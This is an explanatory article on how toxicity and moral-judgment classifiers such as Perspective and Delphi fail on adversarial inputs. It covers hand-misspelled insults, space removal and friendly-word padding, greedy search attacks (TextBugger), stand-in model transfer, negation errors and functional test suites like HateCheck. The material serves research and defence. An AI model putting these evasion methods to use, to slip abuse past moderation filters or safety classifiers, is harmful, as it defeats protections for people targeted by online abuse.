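# How toxicity and moral-judgment classifiers fail on adversarial and reworded inputs

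## What toxicity and moral-judgment classifiers are, and what it means to attack one

A toxicity classifier is a machine-learning model that scores how rude, abusive or hateful people would find a text. A moral-judgment model labels a described action as right, wrong or a matter of choice. News sites and forums use toxicity classifiers to pick out comments for human moderators, and AI companies use them to filter training text and score their language models' output. Moral-judgment models are still mostly research systems. Both kinds of model can match human raters on most ordinary examples but still go wrong when someone misspells an insult, inserts a "not" or rewords a story, even though human readers have no trouble with these changes.

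### From ratings to a verdict

Developers build a classifier of this sort from rated examples. They collect texts, show each one to several people, and combine the ratings into a label y, which may be the majority verdict or the share of raters who called the text toxic. A training algorithm then adjusts the parameters of a function f until its output f(x), a number between 0 and 1, lies close to the label for as many texts as possible. The usual measure of the remaining error is the cross-entropy loss:

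L = −Σᵢ [ yᵢ log f(xᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − f(xᵢ)) ]

The loss grows steeply when the model gives a low score to a text that the raters called toxic, or a high score to one they called harmless. The formula doesn't specify what makes a text abusive, so any pattern that predicts the ratings will lower the loss. If "idiot" nearly always occurs in insults in the training data, a model that reacts to the word does almost as well on that data as one that recognises the insult.

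A moderation system turns the score f(x) into a decision by using a threshold t. It flags x if f(x) ≥ t and passes it otherwise. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) attacked Perspective, a toxicity classifier run by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, starting with nine phrases from its demonstration website. The original phrases scored between 79% and 91%, so a threshold of 0.7 flags all nine, while a threshold of 0.9 flags three. Raising t produces more false negatives (harmful items that the system passes), and lowering it produces more false positives (harmless items that the system flags).

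### Perspective

Jigsaw and Google's Counter Abuse Technology team launched Perspective in 2017 as a free API that scores text sent by other programs. To train it, they asked panels of ten people to rate millions of publishers' comments on a scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy". Jigsaw's published definition of a toxic comment was one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is also likely to make someone leave the discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, a review of 241 papers that use or study the service, that the rating scheme accepted either condition alone. Raters could therefore label a courteous comment toxic because it would drive people away, even though it didn't meet the published definition.

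Perspective scores a short text without information about who wrote it, whom it addresses or what came before. It returns scores for toxicity, severe toxicity, threat, insult, identity attack and profanity, and it covers 18 languages. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the system had an undocumented limit and processed only the first 501 characters of each input, so abuse after that point could not affect the score.

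The score is easy to misread because Jigsaw normalised it against a data set in which half the comments were toxic, a far higher share than on any ordinary forum. Even if a score of 0.7 were an exact probability on that data set, giving odds of 7 to 3 that a comment is toxic, it would overstate the risk elsewhere. On a forum where one comment in twenty is toxic, Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by 1/19, and the probability falls to about 11%. Researchers nevertheless often turned scores into yes-or-no labels at cut-offs such as 0.7, which they chose study by study and frequently did not report.

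Jigsaw also retrained the model from time to time without version numbers or a changelog. Retraining made sense because slurs and coded language change, but without versions, each published attack describes the model only as it was on the day it was tested. Hosseini's team ran its experiments on 24 February 2017, and outsiders can no longer query the model as it was then.

Many organisations relied on the service anyway. The New York Times, Vox Media and the comment platform OpenWeb built it into their comment systems, and Wikipedia used it to study its editors' discussion pages. At its peak, it handled 500 million requests a day. In Tech Brew's 2023 article *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*, Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering for the product, said that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all used it more recently to test their language models. Researchers also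 used Perspective scores to filter training text and grade language models.

Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and is offering no direct help with migration. It stopped taking new usage requests in February 2026. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because AI capabilities have moved on and demand for a standalone tool has fallen. Hartmann's group has released Perspective scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 data sets, so researchers will still be able to study how the classifier scored those texts, but they will not be able to test it on new misspellings.

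Guard models, which are language models trained to label another model's inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe, are among the candidates to take over this work. Examples include Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, whose weights anyone can download. A toxicity classifier like Perspective has one notion of toxicity, fixed by its training labels, whereas a guard model also reads a written policy along with the text, so an operator can change what counts as unsafe by editing the policy. Hartmann and colleagues consider the explicit definition an improvement, but object that it leaves the choice of definition to whoever writes the prompt, usually with no better record of versions than Perspective had. An experimenter can also reword the policy as well as the item under judgment.

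### Delphi

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released Delphi, the best-known moral-judgment model, in 2021. A user types an action, a question or a moral claim, such as "helping a friend spread fake news", and the model returns a short verdict, in this case "it's bad". It also classifies actions as positive, negative or discretionary (up to the person). Delphi has no threshold to set, because it generates the class as text.

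Delphi started as T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters that turns one piece of text into another. Further training on common-sense question answering produced a model called UNICORN, which the Delphi team then trained on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million moral judgments by crowdworkers. Most of the raters were educated white Americans. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues assembled the collection from existing data sets (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). The largest of these, Social Chemistry, draws its situations from Reddit confessions, the "Am I the Asshole?" forum, an advice column and a corpus of short stories. A much smaller one consists of social media posts that raters had marked for offensiveness, so the moral-judgment model was also trained on a little toxicity data.

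The figure of 1.7 million overstates the number of separate judgments in the Norm Bank. Social Chemistry holds 292,000 rules of thumb about 104,000 situations, yet it supplies over 970,000 items of the Norm Bank's free-form part. The team reached that number by turning statements into questions, adding context to actions and varying the grammar, so that "eat pizza", "ate pizza" and "eating pizza" all have the same label. For another 478,000 items, they took rules of thumb and used partly automatic methods to add versions with the judgment reversed, which Delphi had to learn to reject. The training data therefore included simple rewordings that kept the verdict and simple reversals that changed it, so a complete lack of such examples cannot explain Delphi's inconsistent answers to reworded questions.

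Delphi's main result comes from Norm Bank items that the team held out of training. In the journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) report that Delphi's verdicts on these items were correct 92.8% of the time, against 60.2% for OpenAI's GPT-3, which dates from 2020. The most recent systems in the paper, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, reached 79.4% and 79.5% without examples in the prompt. These figures don't show how Delphi would compare with the language models of 2026.

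A good part of Delphi's original lead over GPT-3 seems to have come from learning the expected form of answer and how these raters usually judged. GPT-3's score rose from 60.2% to 82.8% when the prompt included worked examples from the training data, which cut Delphi's lead from about 33 percentage points to 10. Delphi itself reached 86.9% after training on 0.1% of the data, roughly 1,400 items. Because the test items come from the same sources as the training items, Delphi's 92.8% measures agreement with one population of raters on one style of question. It doesn't show how well the verdicts would hold if the same questions were worded in unfamiliar ways.

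### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that the classifier errs although a human would still judge it correctly. To state this exactly, write C(x) for the label that the classifier gives to a text x, h(x) for the label that human readers give it, and d(x, x′) for some measure of how far apart two texts are. Take a text x on which the classifier is right, so that C(x) = h(x). Then x′ is an adversarial example derived from x if it meets three conditions:

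- d(x, x′) ≤ ε, so the two texts are close
- h(x′) = h(x), so the human verdict stays as it was
- C(x′) ≠ C(x), so the classifier's verdict changes

Hosseini and colleagues describe a successful attack on a toxicity classifier as one that modifies a text so that it keeps its abusive language but receives a significantly lower score. Their definition doesn't include a threshold, so a fall from 0.95 to 0.75 would count as a success even though a system with t set at 0.7 would still flag the comment.

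The idea became familiar through work on image classifiers, where d can measure pixel changes too slight for anyone to see. In text, a reader can see every added letter, and the number of letters added is a poor guide to how much the meaning changes, as one of the team's examples shows. The original comment ends "you're an idiot" and scored 84%. Adding one letter to make the last word "idiiot" left the insult intact but lowered the score to 20%, a false negative at any threshold between the two scores. This is a label-preserving rewording, a change that should leave the correct verdict as it was. Adding one short word to make "you're not an idiot" withdrew the insult but lowered the score only to 73%, a false positive at a threshold of 0.7. This is a label-changing edit, a small change that should reverse the correct verdict.

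Only "idiiot" is an adversarial example under the formal definition, because "not" also changes the human label. The classifier reacted to the misspelling, which does not matter, and reacted too little to the negation, which does. Fixing one fault may not fix the other, since a spelling corrector would restore "idiot" but do nothing about "not".

An edit can also cause a false positive. Jigsaw found in its early evaluations that the harmless sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic, so adding "gay" to "I am a man" could produce a false positive even though the correct label stays the same. For moral judgment, the standard example of an edit that changes the correct label comes from Delphi, which labels killing a bear to save a child okay and killing a bear to please a child wrong. If it had labeled both okay, the second label would have been a false negative. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259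 situations with added context of this kind, and Delphi's verdict always moved in the same direction as their participants' verdicts. When the size of the shift also had to match, agreement was 74.5%. These are good results, but the system's builders wrote the situations themselves.

The condition h(x′) = h(x), which makes a changed verdict an error, can be hard to check. Few readers would dispute that "idiiot" is an insult. But when a moral dilemma is paraphrased, a dropped detail or a warmer verb may shift what people think of the action, and then a changed verdict may be correct. Unless researchers ask people to judge the reworded version, they are assuming that the condition holds.

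### Search pressure

How an experimenter finds the altered text matters as much as the alteration itself. Search pressure means how many candidate inputs someone tries and how strongly the choice among them depends on the classifier's output. The studies can be ordered roughly from least search pressure to most.

- Random noise: the experimenter changes characters or words by chance, without consulting the classifier. The error rate shows how well the classifier copes with careless typing. Hosseini and colleagues observed that Perspective was somewhat robust to random changes in toxic words, though they gave no rate.
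- Incidental rewording: a person or program rewrites the text for some reason unrelated to the verdict, for instance to produce a paraphrase or to fill in a template. The natural measure is the flip rate, the share of items whose verdict changes. It estimates how often a user who has no wish to deceive anyone will get a different answer by choosing different words.
- Trial by hand: a person types variants, looks at the score and keeps those that work. The 2017 attack on Perspective belongs here, and it is also a black-box attack, meaning that the attackers could see the outputs but had no access to the model or its training data. Such a study proves that errors exist and are cheap to find. It cannot say how common they are, because the published examples are the ones that succeeded.
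- Automated search: an algorithm generates many candidates and uses the classifier's output to decide which to keep and alter further. The success rate shows for what share of ordinary texts an error lies within reach, and the number of queries shows what it costs to get there.
- Training against the score: a developer uses the classifier's score as the reward or target for another system, such as a language model, and updates that system over many rounds. The score then serves as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people care about. An experiment of this type can reveal whether a rising score still means better text in the opinion of human readers.

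Numbers from different points on this scale can't be compared directly. A flip rate is the average chance that a rewording of x changes the verdict when nobody has selected the rewording for that purpose. An automated search looks for a single x′ within the permitted distance that produces an error, however rare such texts may be. A classifier can therefore have a low flip rate under paraphrase and still fail on nearly every text that someone deliberately attacks. A successful search proves that an error exists, but a failed one may only mean that the algorithm was weak or stopped too early.

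## Attacks on Perspective, by hand and by search algorithm

Published attacks on Perspective began in 2017 with researchers typing altered insults into a web page. By the end of 2018, other groups had written programs that used classifier scores to choose the alterations. Most of these results describe the service as it was in those two years, and later retests cover only some of them.

### Misspelled insults

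Hosseini and colleagues ran their black-box attack through Perspective's demonstration website, which offered sample comments on climate change, Brexit and the US election. They altered the insulting words in nine of these comments by doubling a letter, swapping two letters, putting a dot inside the word or putting spaces between its letters.

All nine altered phrases scored 20% or less, and the average score fell from 85% to 14%. Adding a single dot inside "stupid" lowered one comment's score from 86% to 2%. A year later, for *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) resubmitted the nine altered phrases.

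| Altered words | Original, 2017 | Altered, 2017 | Original, 2018 | Altered, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiiot | 84% | 20% | 95% | 94% |
| st.upid | 86% | 2% | 92% | 38% |
| i.diots, un.educated | 90% | 15% | 98% | 79% |
| idiiots, nationaalists, l.ies | 80% | 17% | 95% | 90% |
| st.upid, ig.norant | 91% | 11% | 97% | 53% |
| stuipd | 89% | 17% | 88% | 82% |
| id.iots | 90% | 12% | 99% | 70% |
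| mo.ron | 80% | 13% | 96% | 64% |
| S c r e w | 79% | 17% | 90% | 78% |

By 2018, most of these alterations no longer worked. Six of the nine altered phrases scored 70% or more, so a forum with a 70% threshold would have flagged them. Gröndahl's team concluded that Perspective's developers had updated the model. The improvement was uneven. The two phrases with only a doubled or swapped letter scored 94% and 82%, while the five with only dots scored between 38% and 79%. This may be because software that splits text into words treats a dot as the end of a word, but nine phrases are too few to tell. *All You Need is "Leet"* (Kahu and Ahuja, 2025) is a student project whose references end in 2019. It likewise found that the 2017 alterations scored high by then, but that removing the spaces between words still worked.

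Hosseini's team also noticed that if a misspelling lowered one comment's score, it was likely to lower the scores of other comments containing the same word. An attacker could therefore build a dictionary of working misspellings and reuse them without testing each comment from scratch. The team gave no figures for how often a misspelling that worked in one comment also worked in another.

Random changes to the insults were less effective. Perspective scored most misspelled or random words at 34%, which suggests it had something like a default score for words it did not recognise.

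The nine phrases don't give a success rate, because Hosseini and colleagues did not report how many attempts failed. They deliberately varied the insults and the types of error, and did not look for the alteration that would lower each score most. They also relied on their own judgment that the abuse was still readable, which is a safe assumption for "stuipd" but less safe for larger alterations.

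Their suggested defences included a spelling checker, which other researchers built as a filter in 2018, and training on misspelled examples. They also suggested temporarily blocking users whose comments repeatedly fail the toxicity check, which would limit how many variants an attacker could try but would not correct the classifier.

### Missing spaces and added words

Gröndahl and colleagues tested a wider range of alterations on far more text. They rebuilt seven hate-speech classifiers from four earlier papers and altered the hateful texts in each classifier's test set. Five of the classifiers took whole words as input. The other two took sequences of one to five characters, so they could still detect parts of a misspelled word. A script applied the same kind of change to every text without using the classifier's scores, so these attacks applied little search pressure.

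The team measured performance with the F1 score for the hate class:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here P is the share of flagged texts that are hateful, and R is the share of hateful texts that the classifier flags. Since the attacks altered only hateful texts, F1 fell only when the classifier missed hateful texts it had caught before. An F1 of 0.00 means it caught almost no hateful texts.

| Classifier and training data | Unaltered | Typos | Digits for letters | Spaces inserted | Spaces removed | Common words added |
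|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on characters, Wikipedia comments | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Neural network on characters, Wikipedia comments | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Convolutional-recurrent network on words, hateful tweets against all others | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Convolutional-recurrent network on words, racist or sexist tweets | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
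| Convolutional-recurrent network on words, tweets about refugees and Muslims | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Recurrent network on words, racist or sexist tweets | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Logistic regression on words, three classes of tweet | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.48 |

Removing the spaces defeated every word-based classifier. Such a classifier has a fixed vocabulary and replaces every word outside it with the same "unknown" token. A sentence without spaces becomes a single unknown token, so all hateful sentences become the same input and get whatever label the model learned for that token.

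Gröndahl's team found that at least one of the classifiers, the network trained on tweets about refugees and Muslims, had learned to associate unknown words with the non-hateful class. This explains why it had seemed unusually good at telling offensive tweets from hateful ones. It labelled 89% of the merely offensive tweets as non-hateful, but on average more than 40% of the words in those tweets were missing from its vocabulary.

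The character-based classifiers held up much better, and inserting spaces had no effect on them. The team therefore recommended character-based models, and Jigsaw later moved Perspective to one. Retraining the two character classifiers on text without spaces made them unaffected by any change in spacing and lowered their F1 by at most 0.03. Word-based classifiers can't be fixed this way. When the team trained them on examples without spaces, their F1 stayed at 0.02 or below, because each run-together sentence was a new unknown word.

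Adding harmless words affected both types. The script added between 10 and 50 common English words to the end of each hateful text, and F1 for the two character-based classifiers fell from 0.75 to 0.48 and 0.50. Spammers had used the same trick against email filters. Gröndahl and colleagues attribute the weakness to classifiers weighing the whole text, which lets enough friendly words outweigh the hateful ones, even though one hateful sentence is enough to make a comment hateful. They argue that a detector should look for hateful material regardless of how much other text there is.

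The three-class classifier was the one exception, as its score fell only from 0.50 to 0.48. Most of its training tweets belonged to a class called "offensive", and common English words were weak evidence for that class. Training on padded examples greatly improved most of the other models. The recurrent network's F1 on padded text rose from 0.27 to 0.68, close to its original 0.70.

The team then combined the two strongest attacks by removing all the spaces and adding the word "love". This reduced F1 to 0.01 or less for all five word-based classifiers, and to 0.52 and 0.55 for the two character-based ones. On Perspective, it lowered the scores of Hosseini's nine phrases to between 15% and 37%. The service described comments scoring below 40% as unlikely to be considered toxic. This same 2018 version had been fixed to handle most of the misspellings, but not this attack.

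Gröndahl's team ran no tests with human readers. They cited research showing that people read words with jumbled middle letters or digits fairly easily, and they accepted that removing every space makes a text noticeably harder to read. They argued that an abuser only needs the target to work out the message, which is plausible for one sentence but less so for a long comment.

### How a search program chooses words

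A search program automates the trial and error that Hosseini's team did by hand. An invented classifier with a vocabulary of a few words is enough to show the procedure. The classifier gives each word a weight w, adds the weights to a constant b, and converts the sum z into a score f between 0 and 1:

z = b + w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄

f = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Let b be −1.0, and let the text be "you stupid old clown", whose words have weights of 0.3, 2.0, 0.1 and 1.1. Any word outside the vocabulary has a weight of 0. The weights and b add up to 2.5, which gives a score of 0.92, so the classifier flags the text at a threshold of 0.5.

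The program can't see the weights. To find out which words matter, it deletes each word in turn and submits what remains:

| Word deleted | New score | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| you | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| stupid | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| old | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| clown | 0.80 | 0.12 |

"Stupid" has the largest effect, so the program starts there and tries three replacements. "Foolish", with a weight of 1.2, gives a score of 0.85. The misspelling "stuppid" is outside the vocabulary and gives 0.62. "Clever", with a weight of −0.8, gives 0.43, which is below the threshold, but it removes the main insult. A check on meaning should reject "clever", so the program keeps "stuppid".

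The score of 0.62 is still too high, so the program moves to "clown", the next word in the ranking. Misspelling it lowers z to −0.6 and the score to 0.35, and the search ends after nine queries. Computer scientists call such a search greedy because it takes the best available change at each step and never revisits earlier ones.

Deleting "stupid" and misspelling it both gave a score of 0.62. This classifier treats an unknown spelling like a missing word, while a human reader still sees the insult. The ranking step exploits this difference by finding the few words the verdict depends on, so the program can change only those.

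### TextBugger and the stand-in model

*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) used a greedy search of this kind against commercial services. The program submits each sentence of a comment separately to find the most toxic ones, then ranks their words by how much deleting each one lowers the score. For each important word, it tries five changes: inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with one that looks similar or is next to it on the keyboard, and replacing the whole word with one of similar meaning. It keeps the change that lowers the score most, then moves to the next word until the classification changes.

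The test comments came from Wikipedia comments that Jigsaw had released through the competition site Kaggle. Half of them were toxic, and they averaged 55 words. The team attacked five toxicity classifiers without access to their internal workings.

| Classifier | Accuracy before the attack | Attack success rate | Words changed | Success rate after a spelling check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Perspective | 98.7% | 60.1% | 5.6% | 35.6% |
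| IBM Natural Language Classifier | 85.3% | 61.8% | 7.0% | 14.8% |
| Facebook fastText | 84.3% | 58.2% | 5.7% | 29.0% |
| ParallelDots | 72.4% | 82.1% | 4.0% | 40.3% |
| Aylien Offensive Detector | 74.5% | 68.4% | 32.0% | 42.7% |

Perspective was by far the most accurate classifier on the unaltered comments, although it may have seen some of them in training. The search still got past it 60.1% of the time by changing about three words in a comment of average length. DeepWordBug, an earlier attack program that picks its changes at random, succeeded 33.5% of the time while changing 10% of the words.

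Li and colleagues report an average time of 103 seconds per comment for Perspective but not the number of queries, which can be roughly estimated from the algorithm. A one-sentence comment of 55 words needs one query for the sentence, 55 to test deleting each word in turn, and about five for each word changed. Changing three words therefore takes roughly 70 queries, which one person could send through an ordinary account.

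An attack's success depends heavily on which words it changes. In another experiment, the team trained three toxicity classifiers and altered about 10% of the words in each comment. When they picked the words at random, as careless typing might, the attack succeeded between 0.5% and 1.4% of the time. When TextBugger picked them using access to the models' internals, it succeeded between 82.5% and 94.8% of the time.

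The team checked in two ways that the altered comments kept their meaning. During the search, a separate language model turned the original and altered texts into vectors, and the search stopped for a comment if the cosine similarity between its vectors fell to 0.8 or below. Afterwards, 297 crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk labelled 500 original texts and 500 altered texts that had fooled a classifier. They correctly labelled 95.5% of the originals and 94.9% of the altered texts. This is much better evidence than researchers' own reading of the texts, though the sample combined toxic comments with film reviews and the team did not report separate figures for each.

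A spelling checker reduced the attack's success rate against Perspective from 60.1% to 35.6%, but it corrected fewer than 10% of the whole-word replacements, which are correctly spelled words. Training the team's own three classifiers on 2,000 altered comments was more effective, lowering the attack's success rate to between 11% and 28%. However, the training comments came from the same attack used in the test, and Li and colleagues point out that a real attacker would not share examples in advance.

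Some altered texts fooled classifiers that TextBugger had never queried. Between 23% and 38% of the comments it produced against the team's own models also fooled Perspective. An attacker can therefore train a stand-in model and do all the searching there, where no one can limit the number of queries.

Brown, Jain and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Text Generation for Google's Perspective*, sent about 10,000 queries to Perspective and trained a stand-in model on the returned scores. They then used the stand-in's internal calculations to work out how to change the input. These calculations give a direction in the numerical space that represents words, but following it rarely leads exactly to a word, so the program looked for nearby words and chose among them by similarity of meaning. Changing three words per comment fooled Perspective itself 25% of the time. Changing more of the text raised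 the success rate, but sending more queries did not. The attack nearly always failed on long comments because they contained too many toxic words.

Their examples also show how a meaning check can fail. In one comment about football fans, the program changed "ignorant racist people" to "not racist people", and the score fell from 76% to 46%. The team counted this as a flipped verdict but admitted that its meaning was "murky". The edit arguably withdrew part of the insult, in which case a lower score was correct. If the 25% includes many such cases, it overstates how often Perspective was wrong.

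Neither paper retests its attack on a later version of Perspective. Li and colleagues reported their findings to the companies, which replied that they would fix the faults in the next version. Gröndahl's retest covered only nine hand-altered phrases, so it can't show whether TextBugger's 60.1% success rate changed.

### The word "not"

Perspective also made the opposite error, giving high scores to comments that negated an insult. When Hosseini and colleagues inserted "not" into their nine phrases, the scores fell by only 6 to 15 percentage points, to between 65% and 84%. A threshold of 70% would still have flagged seven of the nine. Not all of these are clear errors, because the team didn't ask readers to rate the negated phrases, and some are awkwardly worded. For instance, "They are not stupid and ignorant with no class" can still be read as an insult. The 81% score for "If they voted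 for Hilary they are not idiots" is more clearly an error.

The invented classifier shows why negation is difficult for a model that adds up word weights. To bring "you stupid old clown" below the threshold, "not" would need a weight lower than −2.5. That weight would also lower the score of every other text containing "not", including "you are not clever", and anyone could hide an insult by adding the word. No single weight can make a word reverse the meaning of whatever follows it. Perspective was more complex than this, but Gröndahl's team found that the neural networks they rebuilt scored about the same as much simpler models trained on the same data, which they took as a sign that the networks had mostly learned short sequences of words or characters.

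A small test by the same team supports the same conclusion. They added a common swear word to five harmless sentences and submitted them to Perspective. The score for "I love you" rose from 2% to 77%, and "You are great" rose from 3% to 82%. Neither sentence is hateful even with the swear word. Perspective was supposed to detect rudeness as well as hate, so some of the increase may be justified, but a compliment should not score in the same range as "you're an idiot".

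Perspective's error on negated phrases lasted longer than its errors on misspellings. Alexiou and Mertoguno (2026), in *Not-in-Perspective*, retested the first of Hosseini's negated phrases and got a score of 0.80, up from 0.73 in 2017. The paper appeared in February 2026, but the web sources it cites were accessed in April 2022, so the tests may be several years older than the paper.

For a larger test, they took comments from two Jigsaw test sets on Kaggle and inserted "not" before the most toxic words, which they found using a list of profanities and each word's measured contribution to the Perspective score. This produced 382 negated sentences from the public test set and 418 from the private one. They treated every negated sentence as non-toxic, so a score below 0.5 counted as correct. Perspective's accuracy was 0.003 on each set, or about one correct sentence per set.

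Their remedy is a wrapper, a program that leaves the classifier as it is and recalculates its scores. The wrapper uses grammar software to divide a comment into segments that fall under a "not" and segments that do not. It sends each segment to Perspective separately and, when a negated segment scores above 0.5, replaces its score s with 1 − s. The final score is an average weighted by length:

Score = Σᵢ (nᵢ / N) × sᵢ

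Here nᵢ is the number of words in segment i, N is the number of words in the whole comment, and sᵢ is the segment's score after any reversal. Hosseini's first phrase, with "not" inserted, gives four segments:

| Segment | Words | Perspective score | Score used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change is happening and it is | 7 | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| not changing | 2 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| in our favor. If you think differently you are | 9 | 0.120 | 0.120 |
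| not an idiot | 3 | 0.932 | 0.068 |

The condition that a segment must score above 0.5 prevents the score of "not changing", which is harmless, from being reversed to 0.966, which would make the comment look worse. The weighted average comes to about 0.09 (Alexiou and Mertoguno report 0.107), far below the 0.80 that Perspective gave the whole comment.

This version of the wrapper had an accuracy of 0.87 on the private test set and 0.82 on the public set. A variant that estimates the weight of each part from additional Perspective queries scored 0.86 on the private set and 0.84 on the public set. The researchers also tried replacing each negated word with its opposite, so that "not stupid" might become "clever", and scoring the new sentence. The simplified versions they tested at scale reached only 0.37 to 0.42, partly because many swear words have no opposite.

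These accuracies are hard to interpret because every sentence in the test sets has the same supposedly correct label. A program that returned 0 for any input would score 1.0. The tests don't measure how many ordinary toxic comments the wrapper would wrongly pass. Some of the labels are also doubtful. In one comment, the procedure negated "scumbags" and "rot" but left other highly toxic words unchanged. Readers might well still call the result abusive, in which case Perspective's high score would be right. No one asked readers to check the labels, so although Perspective does fail on the simpler examples, the accuracy of 0.003 probably exaggerates the failure.

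Weighting by length would also let harmless padding hide an insult, much as it did in Gröndahl's experiments. A three-word insult in a 60-word comment contributes only a twentieth of the final score, even if it contains no "not". The negation rule is easy to exploit too. In "you are not just an idiot", the "not" signals that something worse follows, so the insult still stands. If the wrapper treated "not just an idiot" as a negated segment with a high score, it would reverse that score and let the insult through.

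## Test suites, audits and the spellings users invent

The negation tests on Perspective left room for doubt because nobody checked the labels with readers and every sentence had the same supposedly correct answer. A functional test suite avoids both problems. It is a set of short texts with checked labels, and it includes both harmful and harmless items with similar wording. The texts are grouped by the ability they test, and the classifier gets a separate score for each ability, so researchers can see, for example, that it handles swear words but fails on negation.

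### How HateCheck works

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built such a suite, *HateCheck*, for hate speech, which they define as abuse aimed at a protected group or at people because they belong to one. This is narrower than toxicity. "You make me sick" is rude, but they label it non-hateful because it doesn't target a protected group.

To decide what to test, the team reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American NGOs that deal with online hate. This produced a list of 59 abilities, and they kept 29. They left out humour, for instance, because people disagree too much about which jokes are hateful.

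Eighteen of the tests contain hateful texts. They cover insults, threats, slurs, swearing, pronouns that refer back to a group, negated positive statements, hate phrased as a question or an opinion, and five kinds of altered spelling. The other 11 tests contain harmless texts:

- innocent words that look like slurs, and slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed
- swearing that isn't aimed at a group
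- negated hate
- neutral and positive statements about a group
- counter-speech, meaning replies that quote or mention hate in order to object to it
- abuse of objects, individuals and unprotected groups such as artists

The team generated 3,495 cases from 460 templates and wrote another 406 individually. The template "I hate *group*" produces seven cases, one each for women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Every harmless case is a small edit of a hateful one, so the harmless tests form a contrast set. "I love immigrants" is the counterpart of "I hate immigrants", and a classifier that reacts only to the word "immigrants" must get one of the two wrong.

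Ten trained annotators checked the labels, with five people judging each case. The team measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is the share of annotator pairs that agreed, and Pₑ is the share that would agree by chance. Kappa was 0.93, where 1 means perfect agreement. For 22 cases, fewer than four of the five annotators confirmed the intended label. The team removed these and all others made from the same templates, which left 3,728 cases.

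### Results on negation, counter-speech and slurs

The team tested four classifiers. They queried Perspective in December 2020, using its identity attack score with a threshold of 0.5. In January 2021 they queried SiftNinja, a commercial service from Two Hat. They also trained two copies of BERT, a Google language model, each on a different collection of labelled tweets. The table gives the percentage of cases each classifier got right on some of the tests.

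| Test | Correct label | Perspective | BERT, 24,783 tweets | BERT, 99,996 tweets | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate *group*" | Hateful | 98.6 | 88.6 | 90.7 | 7.9 |
| "*Group* lives do not matter" | Hateful | 96.4 | 85.0 | 60.7 | 2.9 |
| "No *group* deserves to die" | Non-hateful | 3.8 | 12.8 | 12.0 | 96.2 |
| Neutral statements about a group | Non-hateful | 84.1 | 20.6 | 58.7 | 100.0 |
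| Positive statements about a group | Non-hateful | 54.0 | 21.7 | 52.9 | 100.0 |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | Non-hateful | 15.6 | 26.6 | 32.9 | 79.8 |
| Slurs used hatefully | Hateful | 66.0 | 60.4 | 41.0 | 50.0 |
| Reclaimed slurs | Non-hateful | 28.4 | 39.5 | 33.3 | 18.5 |

Negation shows why a suite needs both hateful and non-hateful cases. One test has 133 non-hateful sentences that negate a hateful statement, such as "No Muslim deserves to die", and Perspective classified five of them correctly. Another has 140 hateful sentences that negate a positive statement, and Perspective classified 135 correctly. The high score isn't evidence that Perspective handles negation, because a classifier that called everything hateful would score 100% on the second test and 0% on the first. SiftNinja had the reverse pattern because it labeled nearly everything non-hateful. None of the four classifiers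 has an average score across the two tests noticeably above the 50% expected from guessing.

HateCheck's annotators confirmed that its negated sentences were harmless, but Perspective still flagged almost all of them. This also supports the findings of Alexiou and Mertoguno's larger negation test.

Counter-speech caused similar errors. Perspective flagged more than four-fifths of the sentences that quoted a hateful remark to condemn it. It also misclassified all 51 cases involving three of the five reclaimed slurs, and was right only on some cases with "queer" and "bitch". Röttger and colleagues point out that such errors penalise the groups that hate speech targets and the people who argue against it.

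Perspective did better on altered spellings than in the attacks of 2017 and 2018. It detected 88.7% of hateful texts with swapped letters, 80.1% with missing spaces between words, 74.3% with missing letters, 74.0% with spaces inside words and 68.2% with digits in place of letters. It detected over 95% of the texts in 11 of the 18 tests of hateful content, so altered spelling still helped some hate avoid detection. The tests did not include texts padded with friendly words, and nobody searched for the spelling that would lower each score most.

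The two BERT models differed only in their training data, which probably explains why they had different weaknesses. The first classified 34.9% of template cases about women correctly, compared with roughly 70% for every other group. The second did worst on cases about disabled people, at 37.1%. Perspective scored about 80% for all seven groups.

A test suite can reveal a classifier's weaknesses, but passing it doesn't prove a general ability. HateCheck's cases average fewer than nine words and have no surrounding conversation, so a classifier might handle a short negated sentence and still fail on a long one. Overall scores also depend on the mix of cases. Perspective's overall score of 76.6% combines 89.5% on hateful cases with 48.2% on harmless ones, and would have been lower if HateCheck had included more harmless cases.

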